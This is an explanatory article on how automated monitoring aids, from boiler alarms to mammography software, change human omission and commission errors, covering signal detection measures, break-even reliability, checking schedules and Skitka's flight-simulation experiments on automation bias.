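# How automated monitoring aids change human error rates when they work, miss an event or report it wrongly

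## What a monitoring aid does and how errors are counted

An automated monitoring aid watches a process, an image or a record alongside a person, and either alerts the person that something needs attention or recommends what to do about it. The person still makes the decision. Examples include spell-checkers, collision warnings, the alarms on hospital patient monitors, and software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms for radiologists. Older aids follow fixed rules, while many current ones use machine learning. Organisations install them to reduce human error, but the aids are imperfect, and a person who has one may stop looking in places where a person without one would look. Whether errors rise or fall overall has to be measured, and the result depends a good deal on how errors are counted.

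Suppose an attendant in a hospital boiler room has plenty of other work to do while watching four pressure gauges, each with a red zone at either end of its scale. A computer reads the same four sensors. When a needle enters a red zone, the computer sounds a tone and displays a message such as "Boiler 2 pressure high, open relief valve 2." The needle in the red zone is the event, a state of the world that calls for a response. The gauges are the raw data, which the attendant could use to judge the event without the computer. Checking gauge 2 before touching the valve is verification. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka used a laboratory version of this layout, with four gauges in one quarter of a screen and the computer's messages in another.

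### Outcomes for the aid and errors by the person

Signal detection theory, the statistical theory of telling signals from noise, distinguishes four outcomes: a hit (the aid announces a real event), a miss (it stays silent during an event), a false alarm (it announces an event that isn't happening) and a correct rejection (it stays silent when there is no event). Aids that recommend actions add a fifth, in which the aid announces a real event but reports it wrongly. For example, the pressure in boiler 2 is high and the tone sounds, but the text names boiler 3.

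| State of the world | Aid's output | Outcome for the aid | What the person should do | How the person can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event | Correct announcement | Hit | Respond | Ignore a true alert |
| Event | Silence | Aid miss | Find the event in the raw data and respond | Fail to respond (omission error, if the silence is the reason) |
| No event | Announcement | False alarm | Check, then leave things alone | Act on the alert (commission error) |
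| No event | Silence | Correct silence | Carry on | Act on an event that only the person thinks is there |
| Event | Announcement with the wrong diagnosis or instruction | Wrong recommendation | Check, then deal with the real event | Follow the instruction (commission error) |

An omission error is a failure to respond to an event because the aid did not announce it. A commission error is following a false alarm or a wrong recommendation that the raw data contradict. Skitka's definition of a commission error covers both people who never looked at the gauge and people who saw a normal reading but believed the computer anyway. A reminder to check would help only those who never looked.

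Joachim Meyer, who studies responses to warnings, proposed two related terms. Compliance is acting when the aid gives an alert, and reliance is not acting when it gives none. Both are sensible while the aid is right, but Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) point out in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* that undue compliance produces commission errors and undue reliance produces omission errors.

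Applying the table requires deciding what counts as a response and what counts as an event. In Skitka's student flight task, pressing any button, even the wrong one, counted as awareness of the event, so only complete inaction scored as an omission. A stricter rule would have produced a higher count. The definition of an event matters too. Billings, Lauber and colleagues (1976), in *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System Quarterly Report Number 76-1*, reprinted an airline pilot's account of a landing at San Francisco. The flaps had jammed partway, the pilot deliberately increased the rate of descent, and the ground proximity warning gave a pull-up command. That alert was a hit if the event is "descending too fast" but a false alarm if the event is "about to hit the ground". The pilot complained that the system used one command for several quite different conditions and did not identify which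 of them had triggered it.

### Four ratios from one set of counts

Say the boiler-room log covers 1,000 one-minute intervals, 50 of which contained an event.

| | Event | No event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid announces | 45 hits | 95 false alarms | 140 |
| Aid silent | 5 aid misses | 855 correct silences | 860 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Four measures follow from these counts:

- Hit rate = hits ÷ all events = 45 ÷ 50 = 90%
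- False-alarm rate = false alarms ÷ all cases without an event = 95 ÷ 950 = 10%
- Reliability = (hits + correct silences) ÷ all cases = 900 ÷ 1,000 = 90%
- Share of true alerts = hits ÷ all alerts = 45 ÷ 140 = 32%

So an aid with 90% reliability can give its user two wrong alerts for every right one. The reason is that events are rare. Statisticians call the share of true alerts the positive predictive value, and Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance in an Aided Visual Scanning Task*, note that it follows by Bayes' theorem from the hit rate H, the false-alarm rate F and the proportion p of cases that contain an event:

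share of true alerts = (p × H) ÷ (p × H + (1 − p) × F)

When p is 5%, as in the log, 32% of alerts are true. With the same aid and p at 50%, 90% are true. The negative predictive value, which is the share of silences that are correct, falls as p rises. It is 99.4% in the log (855 of 860 silences) and would be 90% at p = 50%. This matters when reading laboratory studies, because people may reasonably treat an alert differently when nine in ten are true than when one in three is. Wiczorek and colleagues put a target in half of their images, a far higher share than in a control room or a screening clinic.

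Reliability depends on how many uneventful cases the analyst includes. If the 855 correct silences are left out of the log, reliability drops to 45 ÷ 145, or 31%. If another 9,000 quiet minutes in which the computer correctly gave no alert are added, it rises to 99%, though the attendant would notice no difference. In *Separation Management*, Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) describe this problem with Conflict Probe, US Federal Aviation Administration software that predicts up to 20 minutes ahead when two aircraft will pass too close to each other. Its accuracy looked very high or very low depending on how many pairs of aircraft that were never going to meet were included in the calculation. They concluded that a correct silence should raise an accuracy score only to the extent that it gives the controller useful information. That seems right, but working controllers would have to judge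 which silences qualify. The hit rate and the share of true alerts avoid this problem because neither formula includes correct silences.

These measures capture wrong recommendations poorly. If 3 of the 45 true alerts in the log named the wrong valve, the hit rate is still 90%, because the aid detected those events. Reliability, which requires the whole output to be correct, falls only from 90% to 89.7%. A reader who saw only those two figures would probably not realize that the attendant had received three instructions to open the wrong valve.

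### Why a claim of harm needs people without the aid

Suppose attendants with the computer fail to respond to six of the ten events that it left unannounced. This doesn't show that the aid caused the misses, since the needle might have barely touched the red zone on those occasions, and attendants working alone might have missed six as well. Some cases, such as a faint tumour, may well be hard for both aids and people to detect. The "because" in the definition of an omission error is a causal claim, and no single missed event can support it. The claim needs a difference in error rates between people with the aid and the unaided baseline, which is the error rate of comparable people on the same events without the aid. Skitka therefore gave both groups in the NASA experiment identical events and compared them on the ones that the aid had left unannounced for the aided group.

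Commission errors are harder to compare with unaided performance. Skitka held that they are logically possible only where there is an aid, since a person cannot follow an instruction that nobody gave, and so treated their number as descriptive. But people without an aid can sometimes take the same wrong action. A radiologist reading alone can recall a healthy patient, and an attendant with no computer can open the wrong valve. Where a task allows such mistakes, researchers can measure how often unaided people make them on the cases that the aid gets wrong, and subtract that rate from the rate with the aid. Where it does not, a count of commission errors shows how often people followed bad advice, but not how many of those cases would have gone well without any advice.

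Agreement with the aid needs the same correction. People agree with a correct aid partly because they have looked at the same evidence and reached the same view. Wiczorek and colleagues dealt with this by alternating blocks of images with and without cues for the same people, and measuring how far a cue shifted each person's threshold for declaring a target. The threshold, c, comes from the person's own hit rate and false-alarm rate:

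c = −0.5 × (z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate))

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, and a lower c means the person is more willing to report a target. Compliance is c without cues minus c after an alert. Reliance is c after an all-clear minus c without cues. In an invented example, a person working without cues detects 80% of targets and wrongly reports 20% of empty images, which gives a c of 0. If the same person reports 95% of targets and 50% of empty images after alerts, c falls to −0.82 and compliance is 0.82. A compliance of zero would mean the alerts had not shifted the person's threshold.

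### Averages that hide the failures

Even with a proper baseline, whether an aid appears to reduce errors depends on which events are compared. In a made-up example, an aid announces 180 of 200 events and misses the other 20. Attendants working alone miss 20% of each group, or 40 events in all. Attendants with the aid miss 5% of the announced events (9) and 70% of the unannounced ones (14), or 23 in all. Overall error falls from 20% to 11.5%, but error on the events the aid misses rises from 20% to 70%. A good aid misses few events, so those events carry little weight in the average, and error on them can rise sharply while overall error still falls. A purchaser who asks whether the aid reduces errors and an investigator who asks why nobody saw a particular event can therefore get opposite impressions from the same data.

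Alberdi and colleagues describe how this could happen in medicine. A decision aid might lower the risk for the average patient but raise it for the average patient of a certain age or ethnic group, in effect shifting some risk from some patients to others. It might improve most doctors' performance and worsen that of a few. If the errors it adds fall on cases where mistakes do more harm, total harm could increase even though there are fewer errors.

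An aid that merely makes people more willing to act will reduce missed events but increase needless responses, so a study that reports only the misses will make the aid look successful. Most systems can handle only a limited number of responses. For example, a breast-screening programme that recalled every woman would miss no cancer that further tests could find, but it would soon lack the capacity to deal with the women who had cancer.

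### When the person cannot see the raw data

All of this assumes that the attendant can look at the gauges, but many aids offer no such check. A smoke detector in an aircraft's cargo hold warns the pilots about a space they cannot see into. If they divert for a false alarm, they have not made a commission error as defined above, because they had no access to evidence that contradicted it. Their error rate can hardly be better than the detector's, and studying it reveals little about human judgement. For this reason, Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon excluded such aids from a 2007 review of imperfect automation. According to Rein and colleagues, they included an experiment only if the person could see all the raw data, the aid had no information of its own, and there was a condition without the aid.

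In much real work, the evidence exists but takes time or effort to reach. It may be on another screen, available only by phone, or twenty minutes deep in a patient's record. By the definition, a person who acts without consulting it and turns out to be wrong has made a commission error, but whether the decision was a poor one depends on how much time and effort the check would have taken and how long the event could wait. Occasionally the raw data and the aid fail together. Billings and colleagues described five minutes in May 1976 when radar processing stopped at the Miami air traffic centre and the "display frozen" warning also failed, leaving controllers with a picture that looked normal. It would make no sense to count omission errors against those controllers.

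### Where "complacency" and "automation bias" came from

Both terms reached this field through aviation, and complacency is the older. NASA opened its confidential incident-reporting system in April 1976, and in its first quarterly report Billings and colleagues warned of human problems with automated warning and alerting functions. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, traces to that reporting system an early definition of complacency as self-satisfaction that may lead to a lapse of vigilance, based on an unjustified assumption that all is well with the system. The review explains complacency largely by competition for attention.

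The word "complacency" describes a state of mind and implies some blame. Neville Moray objected that it faults the operator when the problem often lies in the design of the aid, and Alberdi and colleagues found no general agreement on what the word means or how to measure it. A more testable definition treats complacency as checking an automated system less often than its chance of failure warrants. Researchers who use this definition must specify how much checking would have been enough before they conclude that an operator did too little.

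The term "automation bias" dates from the 1990s. Alberdi and colleagues credit it to *Automation Bias*, a 1998 study of airline pilots by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues. But that study called the phenomenon recently documented, and *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) had already used the term and defined both omission and commission errors. In these early papers, automation bias meant the errors people made when they used automated cues as a shortcut instead of searching vigilantly for information. Later writers tend to mean the inclination behind the errors. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, by Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, for example, applies the term to AI systems and defines it as a tendency to over-rely on an automated system.

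The later usage is more convenient, provided one drops the "over-". If automation bias means using an aid's output instead of searching for and weighing evidence oneself, researchers can count the errors separately and then ask how many of them the habit explains. It may not explain them all. Alberdi and colleagues argue that a person can miss an event simply for lack of time, after working through a long run of false prompts from an aid they don't even trust.

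## What theory predicts when a person and an aid watch together

Engineers often add a second component so that a system keeps working when the first one fails, and the same analysis applies to a person with a monitoring aid. Suppose the person misses 20% of events when working alone and the aid misses 5%. If the two watch independently, the pair misses 20% × 5% = 1% of events. If the person stops looking and waits for the aid's alert, the pair misses the same 5% as the aid. A person who still glances at the gauges occasionally might miss 60% of the events that the aid misses, and the pair would then miss 60% × 5% = 3%. All three results assume that the person heeds every alert.

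The benefit therefore depends on how often the person also misses the events that the aid misses. Neither the aid's specification nor the person's unaided record shows this rate. In this example, the pair does better than the person alone even if the person misses all of those events, because the aid misses far fewer events than the person does. Such an aid could increase missed events overall only if the person also failed to act on many of its correct alerts (about one in six, if the person caught none of the events the aid missed).

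Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, wrote the general form of this calculation for software that marks suspicious features on mammograms:

missed events = (share the aid announces × person's miss rate on those) + (share the aid misses × person's miss rate on those)

The first term matters in their case because a radiologist who notices a feature must also judge whether it is likely to be cancer, and the software doesn't help with that. If the radiologist misjudges 10% of the features that either the radiologist or the software picks out, the 1% in the example becomes 1% + (10% × 99%) = 10.9%.

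### When both find the same events hard

Multiplying the two miss rates is valid only if two conditions hold. First, the person must search as thoroughly as they would without the aid. This is why the software's intended procedure has the radiologist read the films before looking at the marks, though Strigini and colleagues doubted that readers reliably follow it. Second, the events the aid misses must be no harder for the person to detect than the rest. This condition can fail even if the person's effort never changes.

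Suppose one event in five is hard to see. The person misses 60% of the hard events and 10% of the easy ones, which averages to 20%. The aid misses 21% of the hard events and 1% of the easy ones, which averages to 5%. These are the same averages as before, but now 2.6% of events get past both the person and the aid, instead of 1%. The extra 1.6 points are the covariance of the two miss rates, which measures how much they rise and fall together across events. The person also misses 52% of the events the aid misses, even without relying on the aid at all. Compared with the person's usual 20%, that would look like strong evidence of automation bias.

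The effect can also reverse. If the aid missed 1% of the hard events and 6% of the easy ones, its average miss rate would still be 5%, but the pair would miss only 0.6% of events. An aid that catches the events people tend to miss can therefore reduce the pair's misses more than an aid with a lower average miss rate.

Strigini and colleagues worked through a related example with invented but realistic figures, in which 90% of cancers were easy to detect and 10% were difficult. The software missed 7% of the easy cancers and 41% of the difficult ones. Readers missed 14% of easy cancers when the software marked them and 18% when it did not. For difficult cancers, they missed 40% with a mark and 90% without one. Overall, readers using the software missed 18.9% of cancers. Cutting the software's misses on easy cancers to a tenth lowered the readers' overall miss rate only to 18.7%, since they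 did nearly as well on those cancers without a mark. The same improvement on difficult cancers lowered it to 17.1%. Even if the software missed no cancers, readers would still miss 16.6%, because they would dismiss some correctly marked ones.

The gap between 40% and 90% might exist only because the "difficult" group mixes cancers that readers and software can both manage with cancers that both miss, and not because the software's silence does harm. The calculation also assumes that readers' behaviour stays the same as the software improves. Strigini and colleagues thought this reasonable for small improvements in screening, where cancers are so rare that readers would hardly notice the change, but readers who did notice might become less attentive.

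### Break-even reliability

Whether an aid reduces errors on balance depends on how much people gain when it is right and how much they lose when it is wrong. Let g be the drop in a person's error rate on events that the aid handles correctly, and l the rise in error rate on events where it fails, both measured against the unaided baseline. If the aid is right in a proportion r of events, the net reduction in errors is

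r × g − (1 − r) × l

Setting this to zero and solving for r gives the break-even reliability:

r = l ÷ (l + g)

In the earlier made-up example, attendants working alone missed 20% of events. With the aid, they missed 5% of announced events and 70% of unannounced ones. So g is 15 points, l is 50 points, and the aid breaks even when it announces 50 ÷ 65, or 77%, of events. It announced 90%, so it reduced errors overall.

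The break-even value need not be the same for every task. A person who misses only 5% of events unaided cannot gain more than 5 points, so experts need a better aid than novices do. For someone who follows the aid completely, g equals the person's unaided error rate and l equals the unaided success rate, so the formula reduces to the person's own accuracy. In other words, handing over a task reduces errors only if the aid is better at it. A person's g and l can also change. If people check less as an aid improves, l rises, and so does the reliability needed to break even. In a 2007 review, Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon pooled experiments to estimate a typical value.

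The formula requires reliability to be counted over the same cases as g and l, and it treats all errors as equally bad. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, instead used expected value, which weights each kind of error by how serious it is and accounts for how often failures occur. Their question was whether a person or a machine should detect failures, but the same weighting can be applied to a person with an aid.

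### Combining two imperfect judgements

So far the person and the aid have either caught an event or missed it. Signal detection theory describes what happens before that point. Each look at a gauge or an image leaves an impression of some strength. Events tend to leave stronger impressions than non-events, but the two ranges overlap, so the observer has to choose a response threshold and will make some errors wherever it lies. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two ranges in standard deviations:

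d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

A d′ of 0 means guessing, and *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) describes a d′ of 5 as near perfect. Sensitivity and threshold can change separately. The invented person who reported a target in 80% of the images that had one and in 20% of the empty images has a d′ of 1.68. After alerts, those rates were 95% and 50%, and d′ was 1.64. The alerts made this person much more willing to report a target, but no better at telling a target from an empty image.

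If the aid passes on the strength of its evidence, and its errors are independent of the person's, the best policy is to add the two impressions together, each weighted in proportion to its source's sensitivity. The sensitivity of the pair is then

d′(pair) = √(d′(person)² + d′(aid)²)

For a person with a sensitivity of 1.5 and an aid with 2.0, this gives √(2.25 + 4) = 2.5. Weighting the two equally would give 2.47, so the exact weights hardly matter when the partners are of similar quality. They matter more when one partner is weak. With sensitivities of 0.5 and 2.0, ideal weighting gives 2.06, while equal weighting gives 1.77, which is worse than the aid alone. Joint sensitivity drops more when the same events are hard for both partners. If the random errors in their two impressions have a correlation of 0.5, the best the first pair can reach falls from 2.5 to 2.08.

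Most aids compare their evidence with a threshold and report only yes or no, so a needle barely inside the red zone triggers the same tone as one at the end of the dial. The person can't tell which alerts deserve more weight. The usual account of how people could use such an aid is the contingent criterion model, which Robinson and Sorkin proposed in 1985 and Bartlett and McCarley set out in detail. In this model, the person keeps two thresholds of their own, a low one after an alert and a high one after silence. The best levels for these thresholds depend on the share of alerts that are true and the share of silences that are correct.

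The table applies the model to the same person and aid, assuming that half the cases contain an event and that a miss and a false alarm are equally bad.

| Who decides | Sensitivity | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 1.5 | 22.7% |
| Aid alone | 2.0 | 15.9% |
| Person with a yes-or-no aid, thresholds ideally placed | 2.27 | 12.8% |
| Person with graded evidence from the aid, ideally weighted | 2.5 | 10.6% |

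The yes-or-no aid still helps a good deal. But this ideal user, who looks carefully at every case, misses 64% of the events that the aid fails to announce, compared with 23% when working alone. Silence from a good aid is evidence that nothing is wrong, so a user who weighs it properly will need stronger evidence to disagree. Omission errors can therefore rise even when a person uses the aid perfectly.

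Alberdi and colleagues call this kind of behaviour "normative reliance" and describe how it could arise in breast screening. Because a clinic's capacity is limited, radiologists who recall more of the marked cases may reasonably, perhaps without realising it, require stronger evidence to recall unmarked ones. They would then miss some cancers that they would have caught without the software, even if they missed fewer in total. They may also search unmarked areas less, having learned that these seldom contain cancer. Bartlett and McCarley's participants, however, fell well short of ideal use of an aid.

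### Rare events and false alarms

In the boiler-room log only 32% of alerts were true, but that aid gave a false alarm in one quiet minute out of ten. A much better aid does not escape the problem if events are rare enough. Take one that announces 99% of events and gives a false alarm in only 1% of cases without one, and let one case in 1,000 contain an event. In a million cases:

| | Event | No event | Total |
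|---|---|---|---|
| Aid announces | 990 | 9,990 | 10,980 |
| Aid silent | 10 | 989,010 | 989,020 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 990 of the 10,980 alerts, or 9%, are true. For half of them to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 1,000. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) made this point about cars in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*. Collisions are so rare that most warnings from even a sensitive detector will be false.

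The aid's silences are extremely reliable, since an event occurs in only about one in 99,000 of them. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, produced the same trade-off between reliable alerts and reliable silences in the laboratory by changing only how often critical events occurred. As the share of true alerts rose from 10% to 90%, the share of correct silences fell from 98% to 41%. So when events are rare, users have good reason to doubt an aid's alerts but trust its silence.

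Designers can reduce false alarms by raising the aid's threshold, but the aid will then miss more events. An aid with a sensitivity of 3 can announce 93% of events with a false-alarm rate of 7%, but raising its hit rate to 99% increases the false-alarm rate to 25%. Designers have an obvious reason to accept the extra false alarms when a miss could kill someone. But according to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, Sorkin and Woods showed in 1985 that a person and an aid together may outperform the person alone only when the aid's false-alarm rate is fairly low.

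A person who cannot see the raw data gets the best average result by responding to every alert or to none, depending on whether enough alerts are true to make responding worthwhile. With access to the raw data, the person can also check an alert before responding. Manzey and colleagues expected people to check most when about half of all alerts were true, because people are then least certain whether an alert is true.

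### When not checking is the right decision

Checking takes time away from other work, so some checks are not worth making. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki used this point in 2000 to challenge the idea of complacency. A person with several things to watch should look most often at those most likely to go wrong, and seldom at a system that hardly ever fails. Someone who does this will still sometimes be looking elsewhere when the reliable system fails. A missed failure therefore doesn't prove complacency unless the person also checked less often than the best schedule required.

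The mathematics of inspection supports this argument. *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* defines the best schedule as the one that minimises the cost of checking plus the expected loss from undetected failures. In the simplest case, failures occur at a steady rate f per hour, each check costs k, and an undetected failure costs L per hour until somebody finds it. With a check every T hours, a failure goes unnoticed for T ÷ 2 hours on average, and the total cost per hour is

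k ÷ T + f × L × T ÷ 2

The average hourly cost of checks and undetected failures is lowest when T = √(2k ÷ (f × L)). If a check costs $1 (k), an undetected failure costs $100 an hour (L) and the system fails once in 200 hours (f), the best interval between checks (T) is two hours. If the system fails a hundredth as often, the best interval is 20 hours. An operator who missed a failure for 15 hours may therefore have been following the best possible schedule, which matters to anyone investigating the delay.

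For a single decision, the rule is to check when

chance of failure × chance that the check catches it × loss avoided > cost of checking

In the boiler-room log, 5 of 860 silences (0.58%) were wrong. Suppose checking the gauges costs $1 in lost work and would reveal the event nine times in ten, and a missed event costs $1,000. A check during silence is then worth 0.0058 × 0.9 × $1,000, or about $5.20, so the attendant should check. With the better aid, where one silence in 99,000 is wrong, the same check is worth about one cent. The attendant should then check only if a missed event would cost more than about $110,000, as a boiler explosion easily might. If 91% of alerts are false and opening a valve needlessly costs $50, a check that exposes nine in ten false alarms is worth about $41, so the attendant should check before acting on an alert, provided the event can wait that long.

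*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applied this kind of reasoning to existing data from a flight simulation. In that model, the best checking strategy was the same however reliable the automation was, so the link between reliability and infrequent checking isn't universal. People with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently but improved over time, which is inconsistent with complacency according to the paper. The improvement is some evidence against complacency, but these people may still have checked too little at the start.

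The main reply to Moray and Inagaki is that the rule justifies a person's behaviour only if the person has the quantities roughly right, and there are reasons to doubt that. The chance of failure is hard to learn from experience. Fewer than 1% of women screened have breast cancer, so a radiologist who reads 5,000 cases a year sees at most 50 cancers. If the software misses one in ten, the radiologist has at most five misses a year to learn from, and may not hear about them until much later, if at all. A person who rarely checks gets even less information about how often to check. People also feel the effort of a check immediately, while the loss from a missed event is uncertain and often falls on somebody else. Alberdi and colleagues add that trust in an aid can be far stronger or weaker than experience with it warrants.

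People may also respond poorly to alerts even when they know the correct probabilities. If 80% of alerts are true and no check is possible, a person who responds to every alert is correct 80% of the time, while one who responds to a random 80% of them is correct only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Yet Manzey and colleagues report that most participants in an earlier experiment by James Bliss and others did something like the second, which is called probability matching.

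These objections show that people could easily check too little or too much, but not that any particular person did. They also make it harder to judge operators by the rule, since the researcher may not know the chance of failure either. *Optimum Checking Schedules* offers a minimax solution for that situation, which is a schedule chosen to limit the worst possible result. It protects against an aid that is less reliable than its users believe, but it requires some checks that would be unnecessary if the aid were as reliable as they thought.

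## Flight-simulation experiments with and without an aid

To use the break-even formula, we need to know how much people gain when an aid is right and how much they lose when it fails, which only an experiment can measure. Skitka measured both in the student flight task mentioned earlier. A journal article, *Does automation bias decision-making?* by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), also reports this experiment. The two publications summarize it so differently that a reader who saw only one could easily get the wrong idea of whether the aid helped.

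### One hundred events

Eighty undergraduates each completed eight simulated flights lasting 8 minutes and 20 seconds. Most of their attention went to a tracking task, in which they used a joystick to keep a drifting circle centred on the symbol for their own aircraft. They also watched a map and pressed a red or blue button whenever the aircraft passed a marker of that colour, which simulated radioing their position. Their third task was to watch the gauges and press a gauge's button if its needle entered a red zone, or a reset button if three needles were in red zones at once. A needle returned to normal after ten seconds without a response, so students who looked at the tracking display for that long missed their chance to respond.

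The flights contained 100 events, or about three every two minutes. Of these, 56 involved a single gauge, 22 involved three gauges and 22 were map markers. Half of the students had no aid. The other half had one that announced events and told them which button to press. It handled 88 events correctly, gave no message for six and gave a wrong instruction for six. The experimenters warned these students that the aid could miss events and give faulty information. They also told them that the gauges and map were always accurate, which they all still remembered at the end. A student who saw a message that conflicted with a gauge therefore knew to believe the gauge.

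The table gives the average number of events that students got right.

| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid handled correctly | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| 6 that the aid left unannounced | 3.56 (2.44 missed) | 5.82 (0.18 missed) |
| 6 for which the aid gave a wrong instruction | 2.08 (3.92 instructions followed) | 6.01 (by subtraction) |
| All 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Students with the aid also followed its wrong instructions 65% of the time. Only one of them followed none of the six wrong instructions, and 46% followed five or six. On the 88 events that the aid handled correctly, students with the aid got 94% right, compared with 82% for students without it.

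The aided group's three scores add up to its total (83.03 + 3.56 + 2.08 = 88.67), but they did not all follow the same scoring rule. Any button press counted as a response to an unannounced event, whereas the 88 ordinary events required the correct one. This may partly explain why unaided students scored 97% on the six unannounced events and only 82% on the 88 ordinary ones. They were probably less vigilant than the 97% suggests, but the lenient rule applied to both groups, so it doesn't obviously favour either.

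Skitka doesn't report the unaided score on the six misdirected events, but subtracting the other unaided scores from the total gives 6.01 out of a possible 6. Rounding can account for the extra 0.01, but a perfect score is hard to believe from students who got 82% of the ordinary events right. Since Skitka regarded commission errors as impossible without an aid, the researchers may have given the unaided group full marks. Alternatively, some of the wrong messages may have been false alarms, for which doing nothing was correct. Skitka's example of a wrong message in a follow-up experiment concerned a gauge that was not in its red zone. In either case, this score probably isn't comparable with the others.

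### Where this aid breaks even

These results are enough to work out the break-even reliability. The gain per event that the aid handled correctly is

g = (83.03 − 71.85) ÷ 88 = 0.127

On the 12 events that the aid got wrong, unaided students scored 5.82 + 6.01 = 11.83 and aided students 3.56 + 2.08 = 5.64. The loss per event is therefore

l = (11.83 − 5.64) ÷ 12 = 0.516

and the aid breaks even at

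r = 0.516 ÷ (0.516 + 0.127) = 80%

The real aid handled 88% of events correctly, well above this level. It cut the average number of errors by about 30%, from 16.3 to 11.3 per 100 events.

The 80% break-even figure depends on the equal mix of silences and wrong instructions. Wrong instructions led to more errors, 0.65 per event against 0.38 for silences. If students responded in the same way to an aid whose only failures were silences, it would break even at 75%, while one whose only failures were wrong instructions would need 84%. The unaided score for the misdirected events is also doubtful. If unaided students really got 82% of those events right, as they did with the ordinary ones, the overall break-even figure falls from 80% to 77%. These figures might not hold for a noticeably better or worse aid.

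Skitka and colleagues write in the journal article's abstract that people without automation "out-performed" those with a very reliable but imperfect aid. That is true only of the 12 events on which the aid failed. Over all 100 events, the students with the aid did better, although this difference was statistically much weaker than the difference in missed events. The NASA report gives both results and describes the overall improvement as modest.

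The aid prevented about 11.2 errors on ordinary events and added about 6.2 on the others, an average of five fewer errors overall. Whether it was worth having also depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Total harm would have risen if the added errors were, on average, more than 1.8 times as harmful as the prevented ones. Every error counted the same in the laboratory, but in a cockpit, pressing the button for the wrong engine could be far worse than missing a radio call.

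Skitka also remarks that the aided students got 88.67% of events right, which almost exactly matches the aid's own reliability of 88%. The match is a coincidence, because the students did not simply do whatever the aid told them. A student who obeyed every message and looked at nothing else would have scored 88 by getting all of the ordinary events right and all of the others wrong. The real students got five of the ordinary events wrong and about six of the others right. A student who did as well as the aided group on the ordinary events and as well as the unaided group on the rest would have scored about 95, so the aided students obtained less than half of the improvement that was available.

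In the report, Skitka states that students with the aid had a 65% accuracy rate on the six unannounced events. This appears to be a slip, because they missed an average of 2.44 of the six, which means an accuracy of 59%. The figure may have been confused with the share of wrong instructions that students followed, which was also 65%. Aviation Today, a trade publication that covered the journal article, gave an error rate of 41% for the unannounced events, which agrees with the average.

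### What the students believed about the aid

Overestimating the aid's accuracy can't explain why the students as a group missed so many events, because on average they underestimated it. The aid announced 94% of events, and about 94% of its instructions were correct. In a questionnaire after the flights, students put the two figures at about 81% and 82% on average. Someone who believes that an aid misses nearly one event in five has a strong reason to watch the gauges. However, the students gave these estimates only at the end, and some may have thought better of the aid during the early flights.

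Skitka correlated the number of errors each student made with their answers to the questionnaire. The more often students thought the aid gave wrong instructions, the fewer omission errors (a correlation of −0.35) and commission errors (−0.44) they made. The correlations with the estimated share of missed events were also negative, but weaker. So the students who considered the aid most reliable tended to make the most errors. Skitka's summary of these results states that these students were the least likely to make errors, which contradicts the correlations in the table and is probably a mistake.

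The errors could easily have caused the higher opinion of the aid, rather than resulted from it. A student who checks an instruction against the gauges and finds it wrong learns that the aid has failed, while one who follows it without checking may never find out. Students who made more commission errors would then report fewer failures, even if everyone had begun with the same opinion.

Errors correlated most strongly with students' answers about responsibility. Students who agreed that the aid let them offload responsibility for the gauges and the map made more omission errors (0.44) and more commission errors (0.66). Those who believed that the aid helped them respond accurately, which it did on most events at least, also made more errors of both kinds (0.44 and 0.59). Aviation Today's article on the experiment listed social loafing, people's tendency to put in less effort on shared tasks,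 among the possible explanations for the errors. The correlations fit that explanation, but students who had noticed themselves leaving the gauges to the aid might well have agreed that it let them offload responsibility, whatever their reason for relying on it.

A more charitable explanation is that the students looked at the gauges less to do something more useful. By Moray and Inagaki's argument, that could be a sensible choice even if it led to some missed events. The tracking task would probably have benefited most, because it needed constant attention. But students with the aid did not track significantly better than those without it, and the two groups rated the experiment as equally difficult and reported equal effort. This is evidence against the explanation but does not rule it out, because tracking scores varied enough between students that a small improvement would have been hard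 to detect.

The errors recurred in the follow-up with a different group of 144 students, where the averages were 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors out of six. The follow-up also tested two-person crews, training about automation bias, and prompts to verify. It had no group without the aid, so it confirms that such errors are common but does not help estimate how many the aid caused.

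### Failing to look or failing to believe

When students missed an event that the computer hadn't announced, the explanation is fairly simple, as they weren't looking at the gauge. Commission errors are harder to explain because some students never looked at the gauge, which Skitka calls short-circuited analysis, while others saw it but believed the computer, which Skitka calls discounting. The flight task could not distinguish the two groups because the researchers recorded button presses but not where the students were looking.

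Skitka therefore ran three studies in which students did not have to look for any information. They read a short scenario in which a computer and a set of gauges disagreed, then chose what to do. Each question included the accuracy of both sources. If people discount gauges in favour of computers, they should still prefer the computer when shown both readings.

In the first study, 70 students imagined flying a two-engine airliner. In the scenario, they heard a bang, smelled smoke and found the aircraft hard to handle. The computer reported a fire in engine 1 and recommended turning that engine off, but the gauges showed that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. Each student made 18 choices, one for each combination of three accuracy levels for the computer, the same three levels for the gauges, and a near or distant airport. Skitka scored a choice as +1 if it followed the computer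 and −1 if it followed the gauges.

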